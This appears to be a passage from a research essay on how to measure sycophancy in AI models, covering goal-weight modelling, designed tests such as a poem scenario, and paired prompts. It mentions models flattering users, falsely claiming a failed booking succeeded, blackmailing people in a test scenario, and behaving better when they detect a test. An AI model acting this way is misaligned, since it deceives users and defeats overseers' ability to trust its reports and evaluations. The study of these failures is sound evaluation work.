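Truth is how well the remark conveys the speaker's real opinion, kindness is how good it makes the baker feel, and image is how well it shows the balance of truth and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The weights ω measure how much each of these counts, and α measures how consistently the speaker picks the best remark. The researchers worked out the weights from the choices made by models including ChatGPT-4o.

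Telling the models to be informative or to be kind moved the weights as expected, and further than the same instructions move people's weights. Weights estimated from some of the choices also predicted other choices much better than random weights did. That is a reason to talk about goals, because they help predict behaviour.

But the formula would also fit a model that had merely learned which remarks polite people make, so the fit doesn't show what produces the choices. Murthy and colleagues also followed open models through training and found that the starting model seemed to affect the final weights more than the choice between two feedback datasets did. This is some evidence against the idea that the models' behaviour was aimed at whatever their feedback training rewarded, at least in models of this size.

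### Are designed tests better?

None of these studies tested the April update, and hardly any put a model in a situation where flattering the user would not win approval. A designed test can do this, for example by having a user share a good poem and mention how much they despise nice editors. Few real users do that, but this doesn't matter when the question is what the model's behaviour is directed at. To measure how often the model flatters users, a thousand reports from ordinary use, collected by a fair rule, would be far better than five such tests.

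Relying on the poems alone has a drawback, even for learning about aims. We care about a model's aims largely because they help predict what it will do for its users. A model might invent faults for a man who admires harsh critics and show no other sign of seeking approval, in which case we would have learned only about one more disposition. The poem test should therefore be combined with tests in quite different situations, such as the failed booking. Williams and colleagues found that a model falsely claimed success in that situation, but they had trained it entirely on simulated ratings.

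A more troubling objection is that a designed scenario may create the behaviour it is meant to measure. A model with no interest in approval might take the remark about the editor as a hint that the user wants faults found, and follow it. Models may likewise have used the affair in the blackmail scenario because it was in the story. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that our wording would make any model invent faults 60 per cent of the time. The evidence from the five poems then falls from about 300:1 to about 19:1.

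A model may also behave better because it detects a test. Adler told Goldman that a developer who trains a model not to be sycophantic may instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". This worry is plausible, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed people more often once researchers suppressed its internal signs of being in a test. Such detection makes a good test result less reassuring, but it is no reason to dismiss a failure.

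Testers can reduce both problems by sending prompts in pairs that differ in one detail. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes evaluations that change the user's stance but keep the task the same. If both prompts look equally artificial, that can't easily explain a difference in the model's responses. The changed detail could still be a hint, so testers should convey the user's taste in several unrelated ways.

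They should also check that their prompts test what they were meant to test. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each prompt around one tactic for drawing out agreement, such as flattery or hostility. Two automated judges then examined a sample. Both spotted the intended tactic in about 76 per cent of the prompts, but they agreed that it was the main one in only 23 per cent.

OpenAI could avoid invented scenarios by searching the conversations from April for users who had said they liked harsh criticism and then shared good work. If one user in a million did so in a week, there would be about 500 such conversations. Reviewers would have to select them before reading ChatGPT's replies.
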